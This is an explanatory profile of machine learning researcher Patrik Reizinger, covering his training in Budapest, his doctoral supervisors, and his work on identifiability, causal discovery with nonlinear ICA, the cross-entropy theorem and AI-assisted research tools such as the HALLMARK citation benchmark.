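# Patrik Reizinger: career and research on identifiable representations

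## Who is Patrik Reizinger, and what is his present role?

Patrik Reizinger is a Hungarian machine learning researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the University of Tübingen in Germany. He studies identifiability, which concerns the conditions under which training a model on data provably recovers the hidden factors that produced the data. He trained as an electrical engineer in Budapest and began a doctorate in machine learning in 2021. Most evidence from 2026 suggests that he is still a doctoral researcher, near the end of his Ph.D., although one institute he visited lists him as a postdoc.

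### What identifiability means

A few underlying quantities, such as an object's position, its orientation and the direction of the light, determine the pixels in a photograph. Researchers call these hidden quantities latent variables. The data generating process is the assumed way in which latent variables arise and produce observations. A neural network that takes in the picture computes a vector of internal values, called its representation of the picture. Ideally, these values would correspond to the latent variables, but a network can do its job very well without any such correspondence.

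The difficulty appears even in the simplest case, where two latent variables, written together as z, produce observations x = Az, and A is a fixed matrix that mixes them. An observer sees only x. For any rotation R, replacing z with Rz and A with AR⁻¹ gives the same x, because AR⁻¹Rz = Az. Every rotation therefore gives another pair that fits the data perfectly, and collecting more data can't show which pair is the original.

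An assumption about z helps. Suppose the two latent variables are independent and each is spread evenly between −1 and 1, so their values fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees stands it on a corner, so when one coordinate is at its largest, the other must be zero. The rotated coordinates are therefore no longer independent, and the assumption rules this rotation out. Only the order and signs of the two variables remain undetermined. This doesn't work for bell-curve (Gaussian) variables of equal spread, because their values form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a family of methods that uses such assumptions to recover independent latent variables from their mixtures.

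A quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions together determine it, up to a stated ambiguity such as reordering or a linear map. Real data are rarely a linear mixture, and when the mixing can be any nonlinear function, independence of the sources alone is not enough to identify them. Much of the field's work is finding out which further assumptions are enough. Reizinger works on this problem in causal representation learning, which tries to learn latent variables together with the causal relations between them, and in self-supervised learning, where a network trains on a task built from the data itself, without human labels.

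### Education in Budapest

According to his November 2024 curriculum vitae, Reizinger took a B.Sc. (2015–2019) and an M.Sc. (2019–2021) in electrical engineering at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, finishing both as valedictorian. The B.Sc. included a German-language programme and a semester at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in the winter of 2018–19. Ferenc Vajda and Márton Szemenyei supervised both theses. He built a 3D input device for virtual working environments for the B.Sc., and for the M.Sc. he developed a system that lets a CubeSat, a small standardised satellite, determine and control its orientation in low Earth orbit.

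He also worked on satellite control at C3S Electronics Development, a Budapest company, from 2019 to 2021, and in 2023 he and Vajda published a method for estimating a CubeSat's orientation with Kalman filters. A Kalman filter estimates a hidden state from noisy sensor readings and a model of how the state changes. His later subject, representation learning, also involves recovering hidden factors from observations, but the link between the two is unknown, whereas a satellite engineer can write down how orientation produces the sensor readings.

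Reizinger also worked on machine learning alongside engineering. He wrote a 2019 paper with Bálint Gyires-Tóth on regularisation, techniques that keep a network from merely memorising its training data. With Szemenyei he worked on curiosity in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Curiosity is an extra internal reward for reaching situations the agent cannot yet predict, so it keeps exploring when outside rewards are rare. Their 2019 and 2020 papers combined curiosity with attention, a mechanism that weights some parts of the input more than others, first for groups of agents and then for single agents.

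The input device, the regularisation work and the curiosity work each won a first prize at the conference of Hungary's National Scientific Students' Association, two in 2019 and one in 2021. In 2021 the association also awarded him its Pro Scientia Gold Medal, which he describes as the country's highest distinction for student research, and the association of past medallists gave him a special award as the most promising young scientist. He was a finalist for Qualcomm's European research fellowship in 2023 and 2024.

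### The doctorate and the visits abroad

Reizinger's doctorate is part of two programmes, the International Max Planck Research School for Intelligent Systems (IMPRS-IS) and ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems. IMPRS-IS is a doctoral school of the institute where he works. ELLIS is a network that connects AI researchers across Europe, and its doctoral students spend time at a partner institution in another country. His ELLIS student profile, *Patrik Reizinger*, lists April 2021 as the start date and "Causal relationships in nonlinear representation learning" as the topic. In the profile's outline, he wrote that no satisfactory algorithm beyond the linear case could handle complex relationships between latent factors at scale, and that he would address this with nonlinear ICA and causal inference.

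Reizinger's emphasis has since shifted from building such algorithms to explaining why existing networks work. On his website, *Casual Causality*, he writes that he came to see current theory as insufficient to explain the most useful properties of deep networks. He wants to extend that theory to inductive biases, the preferences built into a network's architecture or training algorithm. He is also interested in out-of-distribution generalisation, which concerns how models behave on inputs unlike those they were trained on.

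Reizinger has four supervisors: Wieland Brendel, Ferenc Huszár, Matthias Bethge and Bernhard Schölkopf. Brendel leads the Robust Machine Learning group and Schölkopf the Empirical Inference department, and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems lists Reizinger under both. Huszár is at the University of Cambridge. Judging by publications, the four have been involved in his work to quite different degrees. ML Anthology's index page *Reizinger, Patrik* has 19 entries from 2022 to 2026, of which Brendel co-authored 18, Huszár six, Schölkopf five and Bethge one. These figures are only a rough guide, because the index counts some papers twice, as workshop and conference versions, and omits a few smaller ones with Huszár.

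Reizinger spent his ELLIS exchange in Cambridge from October 2022 to March 2023. In the summer of 2024 he was an intern at the Vector Institute in Toronto, where Rahul G. Krishnan hosted him. The two wrote a workshop paper that year, which is Reizinger's only indexed paper without Brendel. From October to December 2025 he visited Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal. According to his December 2025 CV, his hosts there were Dhanya Sridhar and Simon Lacoste-Julien, and the work included mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings.

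### Who worked on what

Reizinger wrote nearly all of his papers with others, and his co-authors differ by subject. The causal papers came mostly from Tübingen. Luigi Gresele and Jack Brady shared first authorship with him on a 2022 paper about variational autoencoders, networks that compress and then reconstruct data. Yash Sharma worked with him on inferring causal structure with ICA. Siyuan Guo was joint first author of a later paper that treats causal structure and representations in one framework. Guo also worked with him on reinforcement learning, together with Bálint Mucsányi and Benjamin Eysenbach.

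Reizinger has worked repeatedly with Attila Juhos, Alice Bizeul, Randall Balestriero and David Klindt on self-supervised learning and classification. All four, along with Julia Vogt and Brendel, co-wrote the paper with him on ordinary classification training that the ICLR conference chose for an oral presentation in 2025. He worked with Evgenia Rusak, Roland Zimmermann and Brendel on contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give related inputs similar representations and unrelated inputs different ones.

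Reizinger wrote his language-model papers mainly with Huszár, Anna Mészáros and Szilvia Ujváry. He mentored Mészáros and Ujváry from their master's studies onwards, and both went on to doctorates at Cambridge. Mészáros is first author of their 2024 paper about how language models extend rules to unfamiliar prompts, while Reizinger and Huszár share senior authorship, which is unusual for a doctoral student. His newest line of research is interpretability, on which he has written with Aaron Mueller, Klindt and Brendel, and also with Sridhar, his host at Mila.

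### His present role

Public listings differ on Reizinger's position. The Max Planck Institute listed him as a "Doctoral Researcher" in April 2026. In June, he described himself on his website as a "final-year Ph.D. student", and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen also listed him as a Ph.D. student. In early December 2026, Mila's directory listed his position as "Postdoctorate" and his affiliation as the University of Tübingen.

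The Mila label is weak evidence of a completed doctorate, because Mila was already using it in April and Reizinger still described himself as a student two months later. The directory may simply put visitors of his seniority in that category. The newest relevant document is a paper on false citations by Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, which includes experiments run as late as 21 September. In its acknowledgements, Reizinger still says he is a member of the ELLIS Ph.D. programme and thanks IMPRS-IS for its support. That isn't conclusive either, since authors often carry acknowledgements over from one draft to the next.

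ELLIS planned for him to finish his doctorate in April 2024, but his November 2024 CV gives 2025 as the expected date and his December 2025 CV gives 2026. No dissertation or defence notice had been found by early December 2026. "Doctoral researcher" is therefore the safer description, though he may have finished in the autumn without the web pages being updated.

### Newsletter, philosophy and AI for research

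Since 2022, Reizinger has written *The Path to PhD*, a free weekly newsletter on research, failure and becoming a scientist. In the first half of 2026, Reletter's directory listed 166 issues. He describes himself as a first-generation academic and the newsletter as the manual he wishes he had had when he started.

In a more philosophical essay, *The Falsificationist View of Machine Learning*, Reizinger (2023) interprets the field through the ideas of Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that evidence can refute a scientific hypothesis but never confirm it. He complains that the race for record performance hides how fragile decisions are when a model is forced to make them under uncertainty. He argues that a falsificationist view can make systems more robust, and that narrowing the set of hypotheses has value in itself. Although the two literatures rarely overlap, this view relates fairly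 directly to identifiability, since an identifiability theorem describes exactly which hypotheses the data cannot rule out.

His most recent side interest is the use of AI in research. In *Skills, Benchmarks, and Verification Are What AI-Assisted Research Needs*, a paper for P-AGI, a workshop on artificial general intelligence at ICLR 2026 in Rio de Janeiro, he argues that researchers adopted AI tools faster than anyone worked out where the tools fail. Papers with invented references passed peer review at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, and low-quality machine-written submissions are straining the review system. He proposes shared infrastructure called the Research Agora, which would combine a marketplace of reusable AI workflows ("skills") with benchmarks for comparing them and tests that check their output before anyone relies on it.

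Reizinger has released working examples of the workflows and the checks, but the benchmark part was still a proposal in *The Evolution Stack*, the project's guide for newcomers. The guide's rule is "delegate generation, protect judgment", meaning that users should let the AI draft code or format references but decide for themselves which papers matter and what a result means. It also reports a survey of 38 machine learning researchers, of whom 74% verify AI output when coding and only 11% when looking for ideas. The guide attributes this gap entirely to tooling, since code has test suites and ideas have nothing comparable. That seems too strong a conclusion for so small a survey. People may also check ideas less because a bad idea is easy to discard.

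Reference checking is the only part of this programme with a substantial evaluation. Kayoon Kim, Brendel and Reizinger built HALLMARK, a benchmark for software that tries to detect false citations. It holds 2,526 bibliography entries, of which 1,036 are genuine, and sorts the false ones into 14 types. Some false entries are easy to catch, such as those with a document identifier that leads nowhere, while others have a title that differs from a real paper's by a word or two. Most were made by altering real entries or prompting a language model, but 108 come from actual incidents.

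The main finding is that the independent tools tested wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 70.2% of genuine references. Even the low end of that range is a problem when false citations are rare. Kim and colleagues consider a 2% rate of false references realistic for a conference, which would mean 20 in every 1,000. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most precise of the independent tools, would catch about 10 of those 20 and wrongly flag about 49 of the 980 genuine references, so about one flag in six would be right. Giving a model access to bibliographic databases helped it detect more false references but left false alarms high or made them much worse, because the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, and every database has gaps.

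A two-stage arrangement did far better. A rule-based program, bibtex-updater, handles the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as that model, the arrangement caught 99% of false entries and wrongly flagged 3.7% of genuine ones. However, the team developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark and treats these figures as an upper bound. The program's own false-alarm rate on the 831-entry test set was 33.8% on the *HALLMARK* project page in June 2026 and 8.0% in the later paper. The ranking also depends on how citation errors are classified. If citing a real paper with the wrong venue or authors counts as an ordinary mistake, and flagging it counts as a false alarm, bibtex-updater alone outperforms the two-stage version. Conferences have not yet agreed on how to classify such citations.

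## What has he shown about recovering causal structure from data?

Altitude affects temperature, not the other way around, but a table of paired measurements shows only that the two are related. In general, a model in which either one causes the other can reproduce the table exactly. Causal discovery is the attempt to infer the direction from such data. With more variables, the goal is to recover a directed acyclic graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and no loops. As in the rotation example, choosing between the candidates requires a further assumption, and Reizinger's causal papers are about which assumptions are enough.

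### Autoencoders and independent mechanisms

The earliest of these papers uses a principle from causality to explain why a popular kind of network often finds the true latent variables, but it doesn't recover a graph.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The decoder turns latent variables z into an observation x, and the encoder goes from x back to an estimate of z. The model draws z from a simple distribution p₀(z) with independent components, computes f(z) and adds Gaussian noise of variance 1/γ². Ideally, training would maximise log p(x), the log-probability of the data under the model, but computing it means averaging over every possible z. The encoder offers a way round this. For each x it outputs a Gaussian q(z|x), with a mean and a separate variance for each latent variable, and training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO) instead:

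ELBO = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p₀(z)) = log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a non-negative measure of how much two distributions differ. The first expression rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises an encoder whose distribution differs from p₀. In the second, the ELBO equals log p(x) minus the KL divergence between the encoder's Gaussian and the true posterior p(z|x), the distribution of z given x.

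In *Embrace the Gap*, Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022) argue that the gap between a VAE's training objective (the ELBO) and log p(x) is useful, although it looks like just a drawback of the approximation. VAEs often recover the true latent variables of a nonlinear model, even though maximising log p(x) alone can't single them out, and the gap may be the reason.

Their argument concerns small decoder noise. In that case x almost determines z, and the true posterior is a tiny cloud around f⁻¹(x). Let J be the decoder's Jacobian, its matrix of partial derivatives. Column J_i gives the direction and speed at which the output moves when z_i changes, and the covariance of the cloud is roughly (JᵀJ)⁻¹/γ². The encoder, however, has only separate variances to work with, so its clouds always line up with the latent axes. The two clouds can match only if JᵀJ is diagonal, which means that the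 columns of J are orthogonal. For any other decoder, even the best encoder leaves a mismatch, and for two such Gaussians it comes to

c = Σ log‖J_i‖ − log|det J|.

The main theorem is that, with the best encoder, the ELBO equals log p(x) − c up to an error that shrinks like 1/γ². Training therefore favours decoders with orthogonal columns among those that fit the data equally well.

If a decoder has columns (1,0) and (1,1), their lengths are 1 and √2 and the determinant is 1, so c = log √2 ≈ 0.35. With columns (1,0) and (0,1), c is 0. Stretching a column does not change c, so (3,0) and (0,1) also give log 3 − log 3 = 0. Geometrically, c is the log of the ratio of the area of a rectangle with the same side lengths as the columns to the area of the parallelogram they span.

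This contrast comes from independent mechanism analysis (IMA), which Gresele and others had proposed shortly before. Under IMA, each latent variable should influence the observation in its own way, without fine-tuning to the others. "Independent" here refers to the directions of influence, not statistical independence.

The experiments support the mechanism fairly well. In one, the team fixed the decoder to a function with non-orthogonal columns and trained only the encoder. As the noise shrank, the ELBO approached log p(x) − c rather than log p(x), the limit earlier work had expected. In another, they mixed three latent variables with Möbius transforms, which have orthogonal columns. As they reduced the decoder noise, the contrast fell and the correlation between true and recovered variables rose. When they added a linear map that broke the orthogonality, the correlation fell.

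They also trained a VAE on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, and its best run recovered horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour with correlations of 0.996, 0.989, 0.933 and 0.989. This is weaker evidence than it looks. The team chose the dataset because earlier work suggested that it roughly satisfies IMA, and left out shape and rotation, which are known to cause problems. They also set γ² to 1, compared with 100,000 in the Möbius experiment, and acknowledge that it is often unclear in practice when γ² is large enough.

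The theory assumes that there are as many latent variables as observed dimensions, which isn't true of images, and that the encoder is flexible enough to reach the optimum. No one had proved that IMA fully identifies the latent variables in general, though it rules out some well-known false solutions and there were proofs for special cases such as conformal maps, which preserve angles. Reizinger and colleagues therefore present the gap as one possible reason for the success of VAEs.

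### Reading a graph off a Jacobian

The latent variables of a VAE have no causal links between them. In the next paper, the observed variables are causes and effects of one another, and the hidden quantities are the independent noise terms that affect each one.

Suppose that x1 = s1 and x2 = x1³ + s2, where s1 and s2 are the noise terms. Solving for the noise gives s1 = x1 and s2 = x2 − x1³. The Jacobian of this inverse map has rows (1, 0) and (−3x1², 1). The entry −3x1² shows that there is an edge from x1 to x2, and the zero shows that there is no edge from x2 to x1. Because −3x1² is zero at x1 = 0, checking a single data point could miss the edge, so in practice the method averages over many points.

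The inverse map is the right one to use because it contains only direct effects. In a linear chain where x2 = a·x1 + s2 and x3 = b·x2 + s3, the forward map from noise to observations has an entry ab that links s1 to x3, although x1 affects x3 only through x2. In the inverse map, s3 = x3 − b·x2, so the entry linking x1 to s3 is zero.

In *Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA*, Shimizu, Hyvärinen and colleagues (2012) had already used this idea for linear systems with non-Gaussian noise and no unobserved common causes. In *Jacobian-based Causal Discovery with Nonlinear ICA*, Reizinger, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proved that it also works for nonlinear systems. If nonlinear ICA recovers the noise terms up to order, sign and scale, the zeros in the learned Jacobian give the causal graph.

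Sign and scale don't affect which entries are zero, but order does. If ICA returns s2 before s1, the rows of the matrix swap and the edge seems to be somewhere else. Because the graph has no loops, its variables can always be listed with causes before effects, and the correct matrix then has a non-zero diagonal and only zeros above it. In the cubic example, only the original of the four possible row and column arrangements has this form. Larger graphs sometimes allow several valid orders, but all describe the same edges. The team searches for an order by training two small additional networks that represent soft reorderings, one for the rows and one for the columns.

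Nonlinear ICA needs more than a plain table of measurements. Reizinger's method gets the extra information by contrastive learning on pairs of observations. The two observations in each pair come from similar noise values, and the differences between those values follow a distribution of known form. Monti, Zhang and Hyvärinen (2019), in *Causal Discovery with General Non-Linear Relationships Using Non-Linear ICA*, had relied on data whose distribution changes over time, and found the direction between two variables with a series of independence tests. With d variables, pairwise testing takes about d² tests, while the Jacobian gives all the edges at once.

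Reizinger and colleagues tested the method on synthetic graphs with 3, 5, 8 and 10 variables. The two accuracy columns below are for nonlinear data with a known causal order. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which the method had to find the order.

| Variables | Edge accuracy, Jacobian | Edge accuracy, independence tests | Runs that settled on an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 100% |
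| 5 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 58.3% |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 34.5% |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 27.6% |

With ten variables, the method no longer outperforms independence tests. The score of 0.64 is also close to chance, since marking every entry as an edge would score 0.55 (55 of the 100 entries in a full triangular matrix of that size are non-zero). On linear data the method did better, scoring 0.83 against 0.55. The accuracy figures are somewhat inflated because the team used the true noise terms to undo ICA's reordering. When the method had to find the order itself, edge accuracy with ten variables was 0.92, but most runs never settled on a valid order. These failures are at least easy to spot and discard.

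ICA seems to be the weakest step, and it recovers the noise terms less accurately as the graph grows. The theory also assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that the graph is the same for every data point. The second assumption fails, for instance, for objects that affect each other only when they touch. Very weak edges are also hard to distinguish from estimation error.

### Why changing conditions help

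Pairs of similar observations, signals that change over time and data from several hospitals have all made nonlinear ICA possible. In *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024), Reizinger, Guo and colleagues explain what many such settings have in common. ICLR accepted the paper as a spotlight in 2025.

Data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) if each item is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. They are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged, which is a weaker condition. For example, suppose half the coins in a bag land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%, and someone picks a coin at random and tosses it twice. Heads-tails and tails-heads both have probability 0.09, so the tosses are exchangeable. But they aren't independent, because a first head makes it more likely that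 the coin favors heads, which raises the chance of a second head from 0.5 to 0.82. By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence has this structure. A hidden parameter θ, here the coin's chance of heads, is set at random, and the items are then i.i.d. given θ. If θ never varies, the data are i.i.d.

In causal data, the coin corresponds to an environment, such as a country or a hospital. When X causes Y, the parameter θ governs the distribution of X, and ψ governs how Y responds to X. Guo had earlier shown, with Huszár, Schölkopf and another co-author, that the causal direction is identifiable when both parameters vary independently between environments. The new theorem shows that variation in just one is enough.

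Under cause variability, only θ changes. For example, countries have different distributions of altitude, but altitude affects temperature in the same way everywhere. If the model goes from altitude to temperature, only one part of it changes between countries, but if it goes from temperature to altitude, both parts generally change together, because the probability of an altitude given a temperature depends on how common that altitude is. Under mechanism variability, only ψ changes, as in a natural experiment where two similar populations face different local taxes.

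The same test works for cause variability and mechanism variability. It takes two samples, (x¹, y¹) and (x², y²), from the same environment and checks whether y¹ helps predict x² once x¹ is known. If X causes Y, y¹ doesn't help, because under cause variability x¹ already contains all the information y¹ could give about θ, and under mechanism variability y¹ adds information only about ψ, which doesn't affect x². If Y causes X, y¹ does help, barring a coincidental cancellation. With i.i.d. data, the two samples share no varying parameter, so the test can't distinguish the directions.

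In simulations with 100 to 500 environments and only two samples from each, this approach found the right structure almost every time, whichever parameter varied, and outperformed four established algorithms. The results clearly confirm the theorem, but few real studies have a hundred environments. The theorem also covers only two variables. Reizinger and colleagues expect it to extend to more but haven't proved it.

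The framework describes causal discovery, independent component analysis (ICA) and causal representation learning with a single model of independent sources, causal variables and observations. Causal discovery leaves out the step from causal variables to high-dimensional observations such as images. ICA leaves out the causal links between variables. Causal representation learning keeps those links but doesn't aim to recover the sources. In all three fields, key identifiability results depend on some parameter that varies between environments.

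This allows results to move between fields. Time-contrastive learning, a nonlinear ICA method for data divided into segments, normally requires changing sources and a fixed mixing function. The paper proves that an equivalent result holds for fixed sources and a suitably changing mixing function. For brain scans, that would mean measuring one patient with several diagnostic methods instead of scanning patients with different conditions. The paper also shows that, under fairly restrictive conditions, d + 1 interventions can identify the sources, the d causal variables and the graph together, whereas treating them separately would take 2d + 1.

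### Can anyone check the assumptions?

The main objection to this work is that its assumptions are hard to check on real data. Nobody can inspect the latent variables to see whether they are independent or vary enough. The usual measure of success, the correlation between true and recovered variables, also requires knowing the true ones. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe the field as driven by theory and cut off from applied work. In their experiments on the CausalVerse benchmark, how much causal constraints helped depended strongly on the training task used with them, which suggests that a sound constraint is not enough by itself.

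In the exchangeability paper, Reizinger and his co-authors concede that identification conditions often come "with no clear practical guidance" on how to measure or produce the required variation, and that most theorems assume unlimited data.

One of their replies is that an experimenter can sometimes make the assumption true. *An Interventional Perspective on Identifiability in Gaussian LTI Systems* (Rajendran, Reizinger and colleagues, 2023) proves that sufficiently varied control signals identify a linear dynamical system, one whose next state is a fixed linear function of its present state and its input. The engineer sets the variance of each signal, so can verify the condition directly. In simulations with 2 to 10 control signals, a well-chosen set of variances raised the average correlation from 0.70–0.92 to 0.97–1.00. This seems the strongest of the replies, but it only helps where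 someone controls the inputs, and safety may limit which signals an engineer can send.

Knowledge of the subject can also support an assumption. In *Estimating Treatment Effects with Independent Component Analysis*, Reizinger, Mackey and colleagues (2025) showed that linear ICA can estimate how strongly a treatment affects an outcome when the causal graph is already known. The effect appears as an off-diagonal entry of the inverse map, much like the edge in the cubic example. They admit that their assumptions, including non-Gaussian noise, are "by no means universal", but point to the effect of price on demand, where random discounts take a few fixed values and so can't follow a bell curve. In synthetic tests of this kind, ICA was more accurate than a specialised method in 70 of 96 configurations. It also worked under some violations of its assumptions. When other variables influenced treatment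 and outcome nonlinearly, the error was mostly below 5%, although no theory yet explains why. But the method also assumes that price and demand have no unobserved common cause, such as a local festival, and knowing about discounts doesn't rule one out.

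## What does training determine about a model?

The causal results depend on data with special structure, such as pairs of similar observations or many environments. Most networks learn from simpler data, such as labelled photographs or ordinary text. Reizinger has studied what this kind of training does and does not determine about a model. For classifiers, he and his co-authors proved that training recovers the latent variables up to a linear map, under idealised conditions. For language models, they showed that two models can predict text equally well and still behave differently.

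### Contrastive learning with uneven changes

The classification theorem grew out of work on contrastive learning. In the usual version for images, a program makes two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping it or shifting its colours. The network is trained with a loss called InfoNCE to match each copy to its partner among copies of other photographs. In 2021 Roland Zimmermann and others proved that this training recovers the latent variables if the alterations change all of them to the same extent.

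Real alterations change some latent variables more than others. A tight crop, for example, can drastically change an object's position and apparent size while leaving its class intact. In *InfoNCE*, Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024) therefore gave each latent variable its own weight. Their loss, AnInfoNCE, measures the distance between two representations as Σ λᵢ(fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x⁺))², where x and x⁺ are the two copies, and learns the weights λᵢ along with the network f. They proved that the best solution recovers the latent variables up to rotations and reflections among those with equal weight.

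The usual score in these experiments is R², the share of the variation in the true latent variables that a linear function of the representation can predict. On images of digits generated from ten known latent variables, each altered to a different extent, AnInfoNCE reached 99.7%, compared with 77.4% for InfoNCE.

The true latent variables of real photographs are unknown, so the team measured how accurately a linear classifier could detect the alterations from the representation. Guessing would give 50%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, AnInfoNCE raised this accuracy from 57.7% to 80.5%, but accuracy at naming the object fell from 90.9% to 88.4%. On the much larger ImageNet collection, detection accuracy rose from 74.4% to 79.3% and object accuracy fell from 68.2% to 59.0%.

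Rusak and colleagues traced most of this trade-off to the alterations. It disappeared when they generated the pairs from the assumed process or applied only one kind of alteration to computer-generated scenes. Combining several alterations can change the latent variables in ways that don't fit the assumed bell-shaped distribution.

### The cross-entropy theorem

The theory still differed from practice in two other ways. Practitioners usually discard the last layers of a contrastive network because earlier layers work better, and real data form clusters, whereas the theory assumes they are spread evenly. To address both differences, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, started from DIET, a simple self-supervised method that treats every training image as its own class. The network receives an altered copy of an image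 and must identify which of the N training images it came from. An encoder f turns the copy into d numbers, and a linear layer compares them with N learned weight vectors.

They assume that each class c has a fixed unit vector v_c in d dimensions, and that no hyperplane contains all the class vectors. To make an image of class c, the process draws a latent vector z from the unit sphere with probability density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). This is a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve wrapped onto a sphere, and a larger κ means a tighter cluster around v_c. A generator g then turns z into the image x = g(z). The generator can be any continuous function that maps different latent vectors to different images.

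The network trains with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which penalises low probability on the correct label:

L = E[ −log( exp(β w_c·f(x)) / Σ_k exp(β w_k·f(x)) ) ]

Here w_c is the weight vector for label c, the sum runs over all labels k, and β is a learned scale. The theorem is that if the encoder, weights and scale reach the global minimum of this loss, then f(g(z)) = Az for some fixed matrix A. The encoder therefore undoes the generator up to a linear map, even if the generator is highly nonlinear.

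The core of the argument is short if all classes are equally common. At the minimum, the network's probabilities match the true probabilities of each class given the image. Under the assumed process, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of classes c and a is κ(v_c − v_a)·z, and in the network it is β(w_c − w_a)·f(x). So, for every pair of classes,

β(w_c − w_a)·f(x) = κ(v_c − v_a)·z.

Each pair of classes fixes the position of z along one direction. Since no hyperplane contains all the class vectors, these directions span the space, and the equations give z as a linear function of f(x). Because z and f(x) both have d entries and z can point in any direction, this function is invertible, so f(x) is also linear in z.

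The same reasoning explains why DIET's labels work as well as ordinary class labels. Under the assumed process, copies of two different cat photographs come from the same distribution, so a copy contains no information about which photograph it came from. The network therefore does best by giving both the same probability, which makes their weight vectors equal. The N weight vectors then reduce to one per class, and the equation above follows again. Ordinary classification is the special case with one label per class. Reizinger and his co-authors conclude that an "(almost) arbitrary" classification task is enough. The labels must still follow the clusters, because purely random labels would all have the same distribution and carry no information about z.

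The DIET case requires the less realistic assumption, because two crops of one cat photograph resemble each other more than they resemble a crop of another cat. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not account for this.

### How well does it hold up in experiments?

In simulations that satisfied the assumptions, with 100 classes, κ = 10 and ordinary class labels, R² was 99.8% with 5 latent dimensions, 97.2% with 10 and 82.1% with 20. The decline matters because photographs presumably have far more than 20 latent variables. With 5 dimensions but very tight clusters (κ = 50), R² fell to 65.5%. The team suspects that samples then overlap too much around each class vector. Another likely factor is that the network can predict every label with near certainty, so errors in the probability ratios barely affect the loss. Violating the assumptions was not always harmful. R² was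 99.6% with normally distributed clusters and 85.4% with Laplace clusters, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails.

The next test used DisLib, a group of image datasets with known latent variables. The team trained networks only to name the object's category, then tried to predict other latent variables linearly from the networks' representations. For object size in the Shapes 3D images, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.99, compared with 0.21 from raw pixels. For horizontal position in photographs of a real robot arm's workspace, it was 0.83, compared with 0.14. In the dSprites images, raw pixels already gave 0.92 for horizontal position, so the rise to 0.99 is less informative.

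For real photographs, the team used ImageNet-X, in which human annotators marked yes-or-no factors such as whether an object is darker than usual. Linear classifiers predicted most of these factors significantly better than chance from the representations of two standard ImageNet classifiers. Some factors, including brightness, were also predictable from raw pixels or an untrained network, so they reveal little about training. The annotated factors are proxies and probably not the true latent variables. The result is compatible with the theorem, but many other explanations would predict it too.

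The theorem also requires unlimited data and training that reaches the exact global minimum. A network trained long enough on a finite dataset often puts nearly all its probability on one label instead of learning the true class probabilities that the derivation needs. Some latent variables, such as an object's orientation, also have a different geometry and don't fit on a sphere of this kind.

Two papers from 2026 narrow the interpretation of the theorem without refuting it. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish agreement across training runs from agreement with the true latent variables. Earlier work had shown, with few assumptions about the data, that classifiers can agree across runs up to a linear map. Reizinger's theorem makes the stronger claim of agreement with the true latent variables, and Nelson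 and colleagues count it among the results with strong assumptions about the data. They also credit it as the only earlier work of its kind tested on a real model with real data, though they find no clear separation of individual latent variables there.

Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, points out that a classifier's predictions alone don't determine its representation. Appending extra information q(x) to a representation h(x) changes the representation but not the predictions, provided the final layer ignores q(x). The theorem avoids this problem because its representation has exactly as many dimensions as the latent vector, which leaves no room for q(x). Real networks may well have more dimensions than that, and one of the ImageNet classifiers used 2,048. In that case, the derivation still shows that the latent vector is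 a linear function of the representation, so a linear classifier can find it, but the representation may also contain other information.

### From labels to skills

The theorem also applies to agents that train without an external reward. In Contrastive Successor Features, an agent learns many "skills", each labelled with a direction on a sphere. An encoder φ turns observations into representations. The method uses the change in representation from one observation o to the next, o′, to predict the current skill, and the agent gets an internal reward for moving the representation in that skill's direction.

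Inferring the skill is a classification task with a cross-entropy loss, in which skills take the place of class vectors and changes in the environment's state s take the place of latent vectors. In *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (ICLR 2026), Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) used this parallel to prove that φ(o′) − φ(o) = A(s′ − s). They describe this as the first identifiability guarantee for representation learning in reinforcement learning. It also explains why skills need to be diverse. If an agent acts as randomly as possible, what happens next doesn't depend on its skill, so the skill can't be inferred.

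Experiments in simulated robot environments supported the result, whether the encoder received the state directly or only pixels. Recovery was worse with too few skills, as one would expect if the skill directions don't cover the space. But the proof assumes that all state changes have the same length and cluster around the skill vectors. Reizinger and colleagues defend the clustering assumption by citing the distribution of the learned features. This is somewhat circular, because the learned features match the true state changes only if the theorem applies.

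### A programme for closer contact with practice

In *Position* (ICML 2025), Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues themselves describe the shortcomings of identifiability theory. The theory mostly assumes that training has finished, and it can't yet explain how a network's starting weights matter or why discarding the last layers helps. They propose an extension called Singular Identifiability Theory, which would cover training dynamics, finite data and the inductive biases of architectures and optimisers. They call it an umbrella term for a future theory, so for now it is a list of research questions.

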